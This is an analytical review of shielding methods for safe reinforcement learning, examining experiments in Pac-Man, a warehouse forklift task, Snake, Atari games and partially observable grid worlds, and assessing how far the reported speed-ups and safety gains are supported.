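For a comparison outside games, Jansen and colleagues simulated a warehouse where the agent drives a forklift, carrying packages from shelves to an exit while other forklifts use the same corridors. The agent earns 20 points for loading a package and another 20 for delivering it, and loses 1 point with every step. The episode ends when the agent delivers all the packages, which earns 500 points, or has a collision, which loses 500.

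All the forklifts have to use the exit, so the area around it is the most dangerous. Jansen and colleagues therefore applied the shield only at the crossings closest to the exit and varied how many it covered.

| Crossings with a shield | Average score | Win rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | −186 | 0.16 |
| 2 | −27.6 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 303 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 420 | 0.71 |

The steady improvement is good evidence that the shield caused it, and stronger evidence than a single comparison with and without a shield. Covering more than eight crossings made very little difference, so a shield may only need to act in a few dangerous places. As in the smallest Pac-Man maze, most of the improvement came from avoiding the final penalty. The higher win rate accounts for 550 of the 606 points gained between no shield and eight shielded crossings.

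### Did learning need "orders of magnitude fewer episodes"?

Jansen and colleagues gave every agent 300 episodes and compared average scores and win rates. They didn't count the episodes each agent needed to reach a target score.

They also plotted the average score for every ten episodes. At best, such a plot could show that a shielded agent reached some level within its first ten episodes and that the unshielded agent had not reached it after 300. The shielded agent would then have been at least 30 times faster, provided the unshielded agent would eventually reach that level. "Orders of magnitude" suggests a factor of 100 or more, and a plot with points ten episodes apart would need to cover at least 1,000 episodes to show that.

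The scores also include the shield's protection, and Jansen and colleagues report no tests in which both agents played under the same conditions after training. Random moves make this problem worse. Both agents made 5% of their moves at random to explore, or about five in a game of 100 steps. Jansen and colleagues built their program on a Pac-Man teaching environment from the University of California, Berkeley. The University of Washington's *Project 3* (2016), an assignment adapted from the same course material, has the same default learning settings and warns that a player who has learned a good policy will still do badly in training, because it occasionally makes a random move into a ghost. A shield blocks many of those moves, which raises the training score even if the agent has learned nothing more.

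### What an agent with three features can learn

The Pac-Man agent used approximate Q-learning, which replaces the table of estimates with a weighted sum of a few features:

Q = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃

Jansen and colleagues chose the three features by hand: the distance to the closest dot, whether a collision with a ghost is imminent, and whether a ghost is one step away. The agent learns only the weight of each feature. After each step, it changes each weight by the product of the learning rate, the prediction error and the feature's value.

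This lets the agent learn about ghosts quickly. Suppose all the weights are zero and a ghost that was one step away catches the player. The prediction error is about −500, and with a learning rate of 0.2 the weight for "ghost one step away" falls by about 100. The agent now rates such moves low everywhere in the maze. An agent with a table would have to learn this separately for every arrangement of the game. According to the University of Washington assignment, an agent with a table needs 1,000 to 1,400 games in a tiny maze before it wins more than it loses.

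The unshielded agent in the experiment therefore probably learned early that ghosts are dangerous. But its features don't indicate whether a corridor is a dead end or whether a ghost five steps away will cut the agent off. The shield looks 10 steps ahead, so it can account for dangers that the agent could not have learned to predict from its features. If this explanation is right, the shield improved how well the agent could play rather than how fast it learned, and the unshielded agent might never reach the same score however long it trained.

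Some evidence suggests that simple features can be enough. The course page *4 approximate q learning* tells students that a player with a simple set of features will win nearly every game in a small classic maze after 2,000 training games. Jansen and colleagues may have used different ghosts and mazes, but their unshielded agents might also have improved a great deal after episode 300.

The shielded agent had little left to learn. Two of its three features are about ghosts, which the shield already handled, so it mainly had to learn to move towards dots. Jansen and colleagues describe the trained agents as "basic reflex controllers". Tests with such simple agents can't show whether a shield would speed up learning in a task that requires planning.

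### The uncounted experience with ghosts

Jansen and colleagues observed the ghosts in games that aren't counted in the 300 episodes. They don't report how much data they collected, only that they continued until more data would no longer change the model much. In the preprint, they add that Hoeffding's inequality, a statistical result, can give an upper bound on the amount needed.

A rough calculation shows that the number of observations needed could be large. Estimating a probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 observations by Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose a ghost can be at any of ten junctions and the model divides the player's possible positions into eight zones. That makes 80 situations, which together require 59,040 observations. If a game lasts 100 steps and each step gives one observation, that takes about 590 games, almost twice as many as the agent played in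 training. The real number may be much lower, since the estimates may not need to be this precise.

Whether to count these games depends on how many agents will be trained. The ghost model works in any maze, so someone who trains many agents can learn it once and reuse it. If only one agent is trained, a fair comparison would give the unshielded agent the same number of extra games. Recorded games might also provide the data, and a 2026 Pac-Man experiment discussed later uses recorded data.

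### Snake: calculating risks during play

The Pac-Man shield took hours to build because it had to cover every position in advance, including many that the agent would never reach. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, from a team that included two of the same researchers, describes a shield that calculates risks during the game. The team tested it on a two-player version of Snake.

Each player steers a snake through a maze of corridors and tries to eat all the apples of its own colour before the opponent finishes its own. A player can also win by cutting the opponent off so that it crashes. If the snakes' heads collide, the game is a tie. The learning agent controls one snake, and an already trained agent controls the other.

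A snake can change direction only at crossings. While it moves along a corridor, the program calculates the risk of each way out of the next crossing. The risk is the lowest achievable probability that the snake will hit its own body or the opponent's body or head within a set number of steps. The program accounts for every move the opponent might make in the meantime.

It can also update the risk when the opponent chooses a direction. Suppose the opponent is equally likely to turn left or right, and the agent's snake will crash only if the opponent turns left. The risk is 0.5 before the turn, then becomes 1 if the opponent turns left or 0 if it turns right.

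The researchers timed 200 of these calculations for each horizon. Up to 17 steps, every calculation took less than a second. At 20 steps, the average was still below a second, but the slowest took about 3 seconds. The time grows exponentially with the horizon, and close to 30 steps the slowest calculations took minutes. The length of the snake had only a slight effect on the time.

The program may not finish before the snake reaches the crossing, so the method suits only tasks in which the agent can wait. The method also needs a model of how the opponent behaves, which the researchers assume is available. As in Pac-Man, the training figures don't include the work needed to get that model.

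### A learner that only sees the next apple

The first Snake agent used approximate Q-learning with a single feature, the distance to the next apple. It received 10 points for an apple, 50 for winning and −100 for losing. The shield looked 15 steps ahead and allowed only the safest ways out of each crossing (δ = 1).

With the shield, the agent never lost a training game through a collision, and it earned much more reward than the unshielded agent. But the unshielded agent could not have learned to avoid collisions, however many games it played, because it made 60% of its choices at random and its only feature contained no information about either snake's body.

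After training, each agent played 100 test games. The shielded agent won 96 and the unshielded agent won 54. The researchers write that they kept the shield in place for these games, but it isn't clear whether both agents had it. The difference came from what the agents had learned if both had a shield, but much of it probably came from the shield if only one did. It seems more likely that only one did, because in a later Snake test an agent trained without a shield did very well once it received one.

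### Informed and uninformed shields

The researchers then trained deep Q-networks that took the map, both snakes and the apples as input, which was enough information to learn to avoid collisions. They wanted to find out whether the agents would still learn this if a shield stopped them from ever making a fatal mistake.

An ordinary shield, which the researchers call "uninformed", only blocks actions, so the agent may never learn which ones are dangerous. An informed shield also gives the agent a penalty of 100 points for every action it blocks, including those the agent didn't try to take. The penalty rule of Alshiekh and colleagues applies only to actions that the agent ranked.

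For these agents, the researchers used an absolute risk threshold, λ. With λ = 0.01, the shield allows only actions with a risk of at most 1%. If no action meets that limit, it allows the safest one. A lower λ makes the shield stricter, whereas the relative rule becomes stricter as δ increases. The researchers compared training without a shield, with an uninformed shield at λ = 0.01, and with informed shields at λ = 0.01 and λ = 0.5.

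They tested two sets of rewards, each on its own map:

- **Conservative agent:** 30 points for an apple, 100 for winning by eating all its apples, and −100 for a loss or tie. It earned nothing for cutting off the opponent.
- **Reckless agent:** 10 points for an apple, 100 for any win, −100 for a loss and −50 for a tie. It had a reason to get close to the opponent and cut it off.

Each agent trained for 270,000 steps. The researchers counted steps instead of episodes to avoid favouring the shielded agents.

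During training, all shielded agents earned more than the unshielded agents on both maps. For the conservative agent, the informed shield with λ = 0.5 gave slightly better results than either shield with λ = 0.01. The researchers explain that a strict shield keeps the snake away from apples whenever there is even a slight risk, which gives the opponent time to finish first.

These rewards still include the shield's protection. To see what the agents had learned, the researchers paused training every 10,000 steps and had each agent play 1,000 games without a shield. This reversed the ranking, and on both maps the agents trained without a shield earned more and had fewer collisions. For the conservative agent, only the strict informed shield led to significantly fewer collisions than the uninformed one. For the reckless agent, the advantage of training without a shield was even clearer.

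After training, the researchers tested the reckless agents in 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a shield at λ = 0.01.

| Training | Average reward, shield off | Wins, shield off | Average reward, shield on | Wins, shield on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No shield | 78.13 | 870 | 95.97 | 913 |
| Uninformed, λ = 0.01 | 39.06 | 698 | 93.26 | 906 |
| Informed, λ = 0.01 | 60.28 | 776 | 97.50 | 919 |
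| Informed, λ = 0.5 | 45.05 | 741 | 96.89 | 925 |

With the shield on, all four agents did about equally well, including the one that trained without a shield and received it afterwards. The gap between 906 and 925 wins is small enough to be chance. The agents lost only when the opponent ate all its apples first, never through a collision. In the earlier work on hybrid systems, by contrast, agents that trained with a shield did better. For this agent and map, shielded training prevented collisions during training but produced no better player after the same number of steps. The shielded agents may have reached that level sooner, but the researchers didn't report tests with the shield on at earlier stages.

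With the shield off, the agent trained without a shield won 870 games, and the agent trained with the uninformed shield won 698. The penalties helped somewhat, as the agent trained with the informed shield at the same threshold won 776, which closes a little under half of the gap. The number of games is large enough to make these differences reliable for these particular networks, but the researchers don't report how many times they repeated the training.

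The style of play that the shielded agents learned may partly explain the poor results. All three concentrated on cutting off the opponent instead of eating apples and keeping their distance. This makes sense while a shield prevents collisions, but it is dangerous without one.

The researchers suggest another reason penalties didn't solve the problem. An unshielded agent receives its penalty when it crashes, so it can easily connect the penalty with its last move. An informed shield penalises moves that might lead to a crash up to 15 steps later, and that connection is harder for the network to learn. The size of the penalty may also matter. With λ = 0.01, the penalty for a blocked move is 100 points whether its risk is 2% or 100%, so the agent can't use the penalty to distinguish almost safe moves from fatal ones.

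## Atari games: 43 safety rules and a learned shield

Jansen and colleagues could build a safety model for Pac-Man because they had a map of the maze and could record how the ghosts moved. Atari games are harder to model because their inner workings are hidden in old console code. One team instead tried out moves in the game program itself, and another trained a neural network to predict the game. The first method made trained agents safer but hardly raised their scores. The second worked during training and came with some large score gains, but each of those results comes from a single run.

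### What an Atari agent sees

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) lets a learning agent play Atari 2600 games on an emulator, a program that imitates the console's hardware. The agent normally receives the screen image, 210 by 160 pixels, and chooses one of up to 18 actions. These are combinations of joystick directions and the fire button, plus doing nothing. ALE reads the score and the number of remaining lives from the console's memory, and the points gained at each step are the agent's reward. Most agents repeat each chosen action for four frames, so 10 million steps are 40 million frames.

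ALE has no measure of safety beyond the count of lives. An episode usually ends when the player loses the last life, and *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* notes that agents trained this way often struggle to learn that losing a life matters. Some researchers end each training episode at the first lost life instead, which can lower an agent's performance. The score is also an imperfect measure of skill. In some games, an agent can collect small rewards in an endless loop and ignore what a human player would see as the goal.

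The games are also deterministic, so the same actions from the same start always lead to the same result. An agent can exploit this by memorising a good sequence of actions. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* tested the Brute, an algorithm that does this. In the game Asterix, the Brute averaged 6,909 points, about twice as many as a deep Q-network.

The paper's remedy was "sticky actions", which give the emulator a 25% chance in every frame of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The Brute's average in Asterix fell to 308, while the deep Q-network's fell only from 3,501 to 3,123. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, part of ALE's current documentation, 25% was the highest setting at which human testers noticed no delay. Sticky actions can lower an agent's performance, according to *Environments*, another page of the foundation's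 documentation. One popular version of the games still leaves them out, so two training curves for the same game may not be comparable.

Another way to add variety is to begin each game with a random number of "do nothing" actions, often up to 30. This changes the starting position, but the game is still deterministic afterwards, so a shield can predict exactly what an action will do by trying it in a copy of the game. With sticky actions, the emulator may repeat the previous action instead, so it can fire even when the shield has blocked the fire button.

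### Safety rules for about 30 games

In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021), Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues wrote the first large set of safety rules for Atari games. The full paper has 43 rules, called properties, and gives the number of games as 30 in one place and 31 in another. A shorter conference version has 42 rules for 31 games.

Giacobbe and colleagues detected violations in three ways. For rules against dying, they checked whether the number of lives had dropped. For other rules, they used the score. In Boxing, for example, an agent breaks a rule if its opponent lands 100 hits and knocks it out. For the remaining rules, a program searched the screen for particular colours or objects. This method took the most work and was the most prone to error.

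They called a rule "shallow" if a violation always results from something the agent did within the last 10 frames. In Assault, for example, the player's gun overheats after too many shots in a short time, and the player loses a life. The agent can prevent this by not firing, even in the last frame before the gun overheats. The rule against stepping off the court in the basketball game Double Dunk is also shallow.

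A rule is "minimal" if an agent has to obey it to reach 10% of a human player's score. In Bowling, the minimal rule is to hit at least one pin with each throw. This rule isn't shallow, because the ball takes hundreds of frames to reach the pins. The conference version instead calls a rule minimal if an agent playing at random obeys it more than half the time.

Giacobbe and colleagues admit that their choice of rules is "highly subjective". One rule in Bowling, for example, treats every throw that isn't a strike as unsafe. A violation of these rules can mean a lost life, a foul or just imperfect play.

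The tests covered seven trained agents from five learning algorithms. Each agent played every game from 30 starting positions, and it satisfied a rule only if it never broke that rule in the 30 plays. Since the games and agents were deterministic, one play from each start showed everything the agent would do from there.

The agents satisfied the rule in 72 of the 301 agent-rule pairs (24%). All of them broke the same 24 of the 43 rules, and only 4 rules were satisfied by every agent. Difficulty alone does not explain the failures, because some agents never died in certain games, yet all of them overheated the gun in Assault.

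Agents that obeyed the rules more often tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.69. This doesn't show that obeying the rules raises the score. A skilful agent is likely to do better at both, and some of the rules are based on points or lives, so part of the correlation comes from how the rules are defined. A better test is to make the same agent safer, as the shield did, and see whether its score rises.

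### A shield that tries moves in the emulator

A bounded-prescience shield looks a fixed number of steps ahead by running the game itself. Before each move, it does the following:

1. It saves the state of the game and plays ahead with the agent's own choices up to the horizon.
2. If this breaks no rule, the agent's action goes ahead.
3. If it does break a rule, the shield returns to the saved state and tries other sequences of actions.
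4. It then carries out the action that the agent rates highest among those that begin at least one safe sequence.
5. If no safe sequence exists, it lets the agent do what it originally chose.

The shield needs no separate safety model because it uses the emulator, but checking action sequences can take a lot of computing time. With n actions and a horizon of H steps, there can be up to nᴴ sequences to check. For 18 actions, that is about 1.9 million sequences at 5 steps and about 3.6 trillion at 10. The shield is usually much faster than this because the agent's own plan is often safe, and then the shield doesn't have to check any others. But the Bowling rule would need a horizon of hundreds of frames, which would take too much computing time.

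Giacobbe and colleagues added a shield with a 5-step horizon to two kinds of trained agent, a deep Q-network and the more recent IQN. Both then satisfied all the shallow rules, those for which a 3-step horizon was enough. The shield also stopped the remaining violations of some harder rules that an agent had already obeyed in most plays. It made no difference when the danger lay further ahead. The deep Q-network broke 26 of the 43 rules in every play, with or without the shield, and IQN broke 21.

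The shielded agents earned only marginally higher rewards on average. Giacobbe and colleagues suggest that this is why ordinary training doesn't remove the violations, since an agent trained for points has little to gain from obeying the rules. That is plausible for the shallow rules, but the experiment can't show whether it holds for the others, because the shielded agents still broke most of them. An agent that stopped dying altogether, for example, might well score much higher.

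The experiment also did not test how the shield affects training speed, because the agents had finished learning before they received it. Using this shield throughout training would require running the search at millions of steps, and the search would often have to consider many alternatives because the agent's plans would still be poor.

### Replacing the emulator with a world model

A world model is a neural network that learns to predict what an environment will do next. *Latent shielding*, a method introduced in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021), uses such a model to look ahead, so the shield no longer needs a copy of the game. However, the shield is only as reliable as the model's predictions.

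Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) extended this method in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* and tested it on Atari games during training. They started from DreamerV2, a learning algorithm that already contains a world model. DreamerV2 compresses the screen and recent history into a state. It uses this state and an action to predict the next state, the reward and whether the game will end. It trains its policy entirely on play simulated by the world model, usually called "imagined" play, and uses the real game only to collect data for the model.

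Goodall and Belardinelli taught the world model to predict a cost as well, which is zero if a state obeys the safety rules and a fixed positive number if it breaks them. This requires someone to label every real state as safe or unsafe, and they took the labels from Giacobbe and colleagues. They also trained three additional components:

- **Backup policy:** a second policy that tries only to keep the cost low and ignores the reward. It takes over when the shield rejects an action.
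- **Two safety critics:** networks that estimate the future cost if the agent carries on with its normal policy. The shield uses the lower of the two estimates, because critics of this kind tend to estimate too high and would make the shield step in too often.

At every step of the real game, the shield uses the world model to generate 512 possible continuations, in which the agent follows its normal policy for 15 steps. Prediction errors build up over longer stretches, so the safety critics estimate the cost after step 15, extending the horizon to 30 steps, or 2 seconds of play. A continuation counts as safe if its total cost is less than the cost of a single violation at step 30.

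The shield's limit on the risk of a violation is 10%, but 9 percentage points of that are set aside for errors in the estimate. The shield therefore accepts the agent's action only if at least 99% of the continuations are safe. With 512 continuations, six unsafe ones are enough to trigger the backup policy.

This check assumes that the agent will follow its current policy after the proposed action, whereas the Pac-Man shield assumed that the player would then act as safely as possible. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield can therefore reject an action even when an escape exists, if the agent's policy wouldn't take it.

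In the settings of their later study, the check is lenient about dangers beyond the fifteenth step, which affect the decision only if the critics rate them as almost certain. A violation costs 10, and the limit for a safe continuation is about 9.2. If a continuation has no violation in its first 15 steps but the critics estimate a 50% chance of one soon afterwards, its expected cost is about 5, so it counts as safe.

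### Why the guarantee is weak for Atari

In their second paper, *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Goodall and Belardinelli worked out how accurate the world model must be. One source of error is chance, because the 512 continuations are only a sample. A larger sample reduces this error, but it can't correct the second source, which is the world model itself.

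Their theorem bounds the second error if, in every state, the model's probability for any event at the next step is within ε/n of the real game's, where ε is the acceptable error and n is the horizon. With their settings of ε = 0.09 and n = 30, the limit is 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. They call this assumption "quite strong" and suggest that it may need to hold only in the states that matter for safety. Nobody has shown that a world model for an Atari game meets it.

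The shield also gives little protection at the start of training, when the world model, critics and backup policy are still untrained. The agent has to break some rules before the model can learn to predict violations. An ordinary shield with a correct safety model doesn't have this problem.

### Assault and Seaquest with DreamerV2

The first paper compares DreamerV2 with and without the shield in two games. In Assault, the agent had to avoid enemy fire and keep its gun from overheating. In Seaquest, the submarine had to avoid being hit and running out of oxygen. It could surface only with six divers on board, with at least one diver and low oxygen, or with very low oxygen. These rules cover enemies, unlike those of the 2017 Seaquest shield, which did not affect learning.

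Each agent trained once, for 40 million frames. The table gives the best single-episode score and the total number of violations during training.

| Game | Best score without shield | Best score with shield | Violations without shield | Violations with shield |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Assault | 34,753 | 57,504 | 11,726 | 8,579 |
| Seaquest | 11,400 | 7,040 | 15,697 | 4,889 |

The shielded agent broke the rules 27% less often in Assault and 69% less often in Seaquest. Both agents took the same number of steps, so longer or shorter episodes can't explain the difference.

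The scores are harder to interpret. In Assault, the best score was 65% higher with the shield, and Goodall and Belardinelli write that the shield dramatically sped up convergence. They base this on the learning curves and don't report how many steps either agent needed to reach a given score. In Seaquest, the best score was 38% lower with the shield, which they call "comparable performance".

That description is too generous given the numbers in the table. It could still be right about the agents' typical play, because the best score from many episodes depends heavily on luck. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* warns that the highest score reached in training is a biased estimate of how well an agent can play, and recommends averaging the last 100 episodes instead. This is as much a reason to doubt the rise in Assault as the drop in Seaquest. With one run per agent, either difference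 could be due to chance, and Goodall and Belardinelli call the results "far from complete".

If the drop in Seaquest is real, the safety rules may have caused it. The game gives points for surfacing with a diver, but the rules forbid this while oxygen is plentiful, unless all six divers are on board. Goodall and Belardinelli included the restriction because surfacing early makes the game unnecessarily hard. The shield may therefore have blocked a way to score that posed no immediate danger.

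### Five games with DreamerV3

The second paper uses the newer DreamerV3 and covers five games. Each agent again has one run of 40 million frames, this time with sticky actions.

| Game | Best score without shield | Best score with shield | Violations without shield | Violations with shield |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Assault | 14,738 | 44,467 | 18,745 | 12,638 |
| Double Dunk | 24 | 24 | 877,499 | 66,248 |
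| Enduro | 2,369 | 2,367 | 167,933 | 132,147 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 97,000 | 117,200 | 427,476 | 10,936 |
| Seaquest | 4,860 | 145,550 | 73,641 | 40,147 |

Violations fell in all five games, by between 21% in Enduro and 97% in Kung-Fu Master. They also fell in both tests in the first paper, and together these results are good evidence that the shield makes training safer. Training still isn't safe, though, because the shielded Seaquest agent broke the rules about 40,000 times.

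Scores rose in three games and stayed the same in two. In Double Dunk, every agent that learned the game reached a best score of 24, so that score can't be used to compare them. In Enduro, two algorithms without a world model had slightly higher scores and fewer violations than the shielded agent. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that DreamerV3 may be less suited to that game.

The Seaquest results show that a single run is weak evidence. The shielded agent's best score was 38% lower than the unshielded agent's in the first paper and 30 times higher in the second. The second paper used a different learning algorithm and changed the rules to let the submarine surface whenever it had a diver on board. Dropping the restriction on early surfacing may have helped, but the experiments can't separate its effect from that of the new algorithm or from luck. The unshielded agents also scored much lower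 with DreamerV3 than with DreamerV2. Their best score was 4,860 compared with 11,400 in Seaquest, and 14,738 compared with 34,753 in Assault.

Assault is the most convincing case for a higher score, because the shielded agent did much better in both papers. The likely reason is that a shield can keep the gun from overheating by holding fire for a moment. An agent loses a life when its gun overheats, which happened to all the agents Giacobbe and colleagues tested.

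The shielded agents also learned from labels that marked every violation, while the plain DreamerV3 agents received no direct signal when they lost a life. A third agent in the same study received the same labels but used them as a penalty in training, with no shield. Its best scores were 19,832 in Assault, 97,200 in Kung-Fu Master and 1,940 in Seaquest, all far below the shielded agent's. This suggests that the labels alone do not explain the shielded agents' gains. The comparison is weaker because Goodall and Belardinelli did not tune the penalty for Atari. They used default settings from a different benchmark, and they say the method may be sensitive to such settings.

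Neither paper reports how the agents played after training with the shield switched off, so the scores reflect both what the agents learned and the shield's protection, as in Pac-Man. Without the shield, these agents might do better than those in Snake, which did badly when theirs was removed. DreamerV3 trains its policy in simulated play without the shield, so the agent can make fatal mistakes there and learn from them without dying in the real game. Whether it learns enough depends on how well the world model predicts dangers that the shield keeps out of the data from the real game.

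The shield reduces violations but requires more computation. At each real step, it simulates 512 continuations of 15 steps, or 7,680 steps. Over a training run of 10 million real steps, that is about 77 billion simulated steps. Running them in the compact world model takes far less computation than searching with the emulator, but a comparison based only on game frames leaves them out.

### Newer Atari experiments

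In the largest recent study, *Guardian* (2025), Cai, Zhang and colleagues trained agents on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows only 100,000 steps (400,000 frames) per game. That is 1% of the training in Goodall and Belardinelli's experiments, so the benchmark tests sample efficiency much more directly.

The agent learns from recorded games as well as its own play. A fixed rule decides which actions are safe in each state, and a component called the Guardian replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. The training data contain the action carried out, not the one the agent proposed. When the agent estimates the value of a future state, it considers only the safe actions there, so it doesn't overrate the state because of an action that looks valuable but that the Guardian would block.

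Cai and colleagues report an average score of 3.02, which is 45% higher than that of earlier methods that combine recorded and new data. For each game, the score is scaled as

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

so that 0 means random play and 1 means human level. The average hides large differences between games. In Breakout, where the agent scored 562, a human 30 and a random player 2, the scaled score is 20. Divided among 26 games, Breakout alone contributes about 0.77 to the average, a quarter of the total. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent reached only 0.71.

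The new method scored higher in many games than RLPD, the method Cai and colleagues built on. Scores rose from 1,826 to 2,136 in Assault and from 3,869 to 5,024 in Ms. Pac-Man, though they fell from 4,632 to 4,236 in Private Eye. Besides adding the Guardian, the new method changes how the agent mixes recorded and new data, and it trains on short sequences of play before longer ones. Cai and colleagues found that these changes were critical for faster and more stable learning, so the gains over RLPD can't be credited to the shield alone. The 100,000 steps also don't include the recorded games.

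*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests what happens when a shield's safety model is wrong. It uses a version of Seaquest in which oxygen can run out faster than the shield's designers assumed. In the original model, the submarine loses one unit of oxygen per step. When oxygen falls faster, the method recomputes the shield for a model that allows either rate. Some combinations of depth and oxygen are then no longer safe, and the submarine can't always reach the deepest divers and return. The repaired shield drops some of the requirements that the submarine reach divers but keeps the one about oxygen.

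In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) revise their earlier method to allow rules that depend on the history of play, which they track with an automaton, as in the water tank. The shield also now estimates the risk of taking an action and then immediately handing control to the backup policy, so an action is acceptable as long as that policy has learned a way to escape danger.

That change lets risks build up again, as with the Pac-Man shield. RECREG solves this with a risk budget. If the total risk in an episode of T steps may be at most ε, each step may use only ε/T. In the earlier four-step example, a budget of 0.1 allows 0.025 per step, so the shield always blocks the action with a 0.1 risk. This makes the agent safer, but it also prevents the agent from taking the action once, which would have stayed within the overall limit.

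RECREG comes with proofs of safety and convergence for small environments in which the agent can keep a table of states. For larger tasks, as before, Goodall and Belardinelli use DreamerV3, and the safety guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. They report that this version reliably reduced violations and achieved good returns compared with similar methods built on DreamerV3.

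## Grid worlds with hidden information, and what happens when the shield is removed

The Atari experiments do not show how an agent plays once its shield is removed. Carr, Jansen and colleagues tested this in grid worlds where the agent sees only part of its surroundings and rewards are rare. They described the work in a 2022 preprint, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs*, and published a revised version in 2023 as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. Some of their agents received extra information, some a shield and some both, so the results also help explain why a shield speeds up learning.

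### Tracking where the agent might be

The mathematical model for such tasks is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It works like an MDP, except that the agent receives an observation at each step instead of the state, and many states can produce the same observation. A robot in a maze might observe only that it isn't in a trap, which is true in most of the maze.

The agent can still narrow down its position by remembering what it has done and seen. Its belief is the resulting probability of each state, and its belief support is the set of states with probability above zero.

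Suppose a robot stands in the first cell of a row, with a trap in the fifth cell and open floor below the row. A move normally takes it one cell, but with probability 0.1 it slides two, and it can't tell which happened. After one move to the right, its belief is 0.9 for cell 2 and 0.1 for cell 3, so the belief support is {2, 3}. A second move to the right could end in cell 3, 4 or 5. The robot would land in the trap only if it slid both times, which has probability 0.01, but the shield blocks the move because the trap is possible. If the robot could see that it was in cell 2, the shield would allow the same move, since it could take the robot no further than cell 4.

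In general, if B is the belief support, a the action and z the next observation, the new belief support is

B′ = {s′ : action a can lead from some state s in B to s′, and s′ can produce z}

A belief support is "winning" if some policy starting from it is certain to avoid every bad state and will reach the goal with probability 1. The shield allows an action only if the next belief support, B′, is winning for every observation that could follow.

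For this calculation, the designer has to know which transitions are possible and which observations each state can produce, but not how likely the transitions are. The shield blocks any action that could lead to a bad outcome, however unlikely that outcome is, and an attempt with a small chance of success will eventually work if the agent can repeat it safely. If the shield only has to avoid bad states, the model may also include transitions that never happen in reality, which just makes the shield stricter. A shield that also takes the goal into account needs the exact set of transitions, because otherwise it might let the agent enter a place whose only exit exists in the model but not in reality.

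The difficulty is the number of belief supports. The smallest grid world has 37 states, which form about 137 billion non-empty subsets. Carr and colleagues avoided listing them with a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas. Computing each shield took between 2 seconds and just under 3 minutes.

Computing a shield takes much longer for larger grids. In *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability*, a follow-up with two of the original researchers, the same approach took 6,314 seconds for a maze of 257 states and did not finish within 100,000 seconds for one of 401. The follow-up then divided the larger maze into quarters, computed a shield for each and combined the shields, which took 1,605 seconds.

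### Why these shields also guide the agent

A shield that only avoids bad states may let the agent enter a dead end, where nothing bad happens but the goal is out of reach. Carr and colleagues used reach-avoid shields, which also block dead ends because no belief support in a dead end is winning.

The paper illustrates the benefit of a reach-avoid shield with an environment that has three regions. Region A is a harmless dead end, region B always leads to the goal, and region C carries a small risk of disaster. An agent that picks a region at random enters B in a third of its episodes. A shield that only avoids bad states would block C and raise this to half. A reach-avoid shield also blocks A, so the agent enters B every time.

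The shield therefore contains information about the goal as well as the dangers. In one of the grid worlds, Intercept, the agent has to catch a robot before it escapes, and the shield allows only moves after which the agent can still be certain of catching it. As with the rules for when the FlappyBird agent should flap, part of any speed-up comes from knowledge of how to do the task. Carr and colleagues don't report results for a shield that only avoided bad states, so their results can't separate the effect of this knowledge from the effect of avoiding danger.

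An agent that keeps trying every allowed action will eventually reach the goal, but the shield doesn't limit how many steps this takes.

### Six grid worlds and five learning algorithms

The rewards below are those listed in the appendix to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*.

| Grid world | Task | What is hidden | Rewards | States |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Obstacle | Leave a maze of traps | The agent's position, unless it is on a trap or the exit | 1,000 for the exit, −1,000 for a trap, −1 per move | 37 |
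| Refuel | Drive a rover to the opposite corner without running out of energy | The exact position and battery level | 10 for the corner | 270 |
| Rocks | Collect a valuable rock and deliver it | Whether a rock is valuable or dangerous, until the agent tests it | 10 for collecting, 10 for delivering, −10 for a dangerous rock | 331 |
| Evade | Reach a door before a faster robot catches the agent | The robot, when it is far away, unless the agent scans instead of moving | 10 for the door | 4,232 |
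| Intercept | Catch a robot before it leaves by one of two exits | The robot, unless it is nearby or in a central corridor | 1,000 for a catch, −1,000 for an escape, −1 per move | 4,705 |
| Avoid | Reach the opposite corner past patrolling robots | The robots' exact positions | 1,000 for the corner, −1,000 if caught, −1 per step | 5,976 |

Most of the results are for REINFORCE, which plays whole episodes and then makes the actions that led to high returns more likely. It trained for 5,000 episodes, usually of at most 100 steps. The other four algorithms trained for 100,000 steps each: a deep Q-network (DQN); double DQN, which corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate action values; PPO, which limits how far each update can change the policy; and soft actor-critic (SAC), which encourages varied actions and here had a memory for past observations.

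Carr and colleagues used a mask to implement each shield as a pre-shield. At regular intervals, they measured performance in ten test episodes. They don't report repeating any training with another random seed.

### Was it the information or the blocking?

Tracking the belief support requires much of the knowledge that goes into the shield, and an agent could benefit from this tracking even if no actions were blocked. Carr and colleagues therefore trained agents in four conditions: with no help, with a state estimator that reported the belief support, with a shield, and with both. They published the returns only as curves, so an exact comparison isn't possible.

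The shield and the estimator both sped up learning, and the shield helped more. The clearest example is Obstacle, where the agent with the shield but no estimator needed about 2,000 episodes to learn how its observations related to its position and to future rewards. With both, it learned quickly. The estimator also helped in Avoid.

REINFORCE agents without a shield broke the safety specification in an average of 3,153 of their 5,000 training episodes (63%), while shielded agents never broke it. The published counts don't separate unshielded agents with an estimator from those without, but Carr and colleagues write that both kinds made unsafe choices.

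In a further test, an unshielded agent received the raw observation, the belief support and the list of actions that a shield would have allowed. It still did far worse in Obstacle than a shielded agent that received only the raw observation. The unshielded agent had all the shield's information, but it first had to learn what the list meant, which it could do only by crashing. This is good evidence that blocking actions helps more than information alone, at least within 5,000 episodes. However, the result comes from one grid world, and the agents used mostly default settings.

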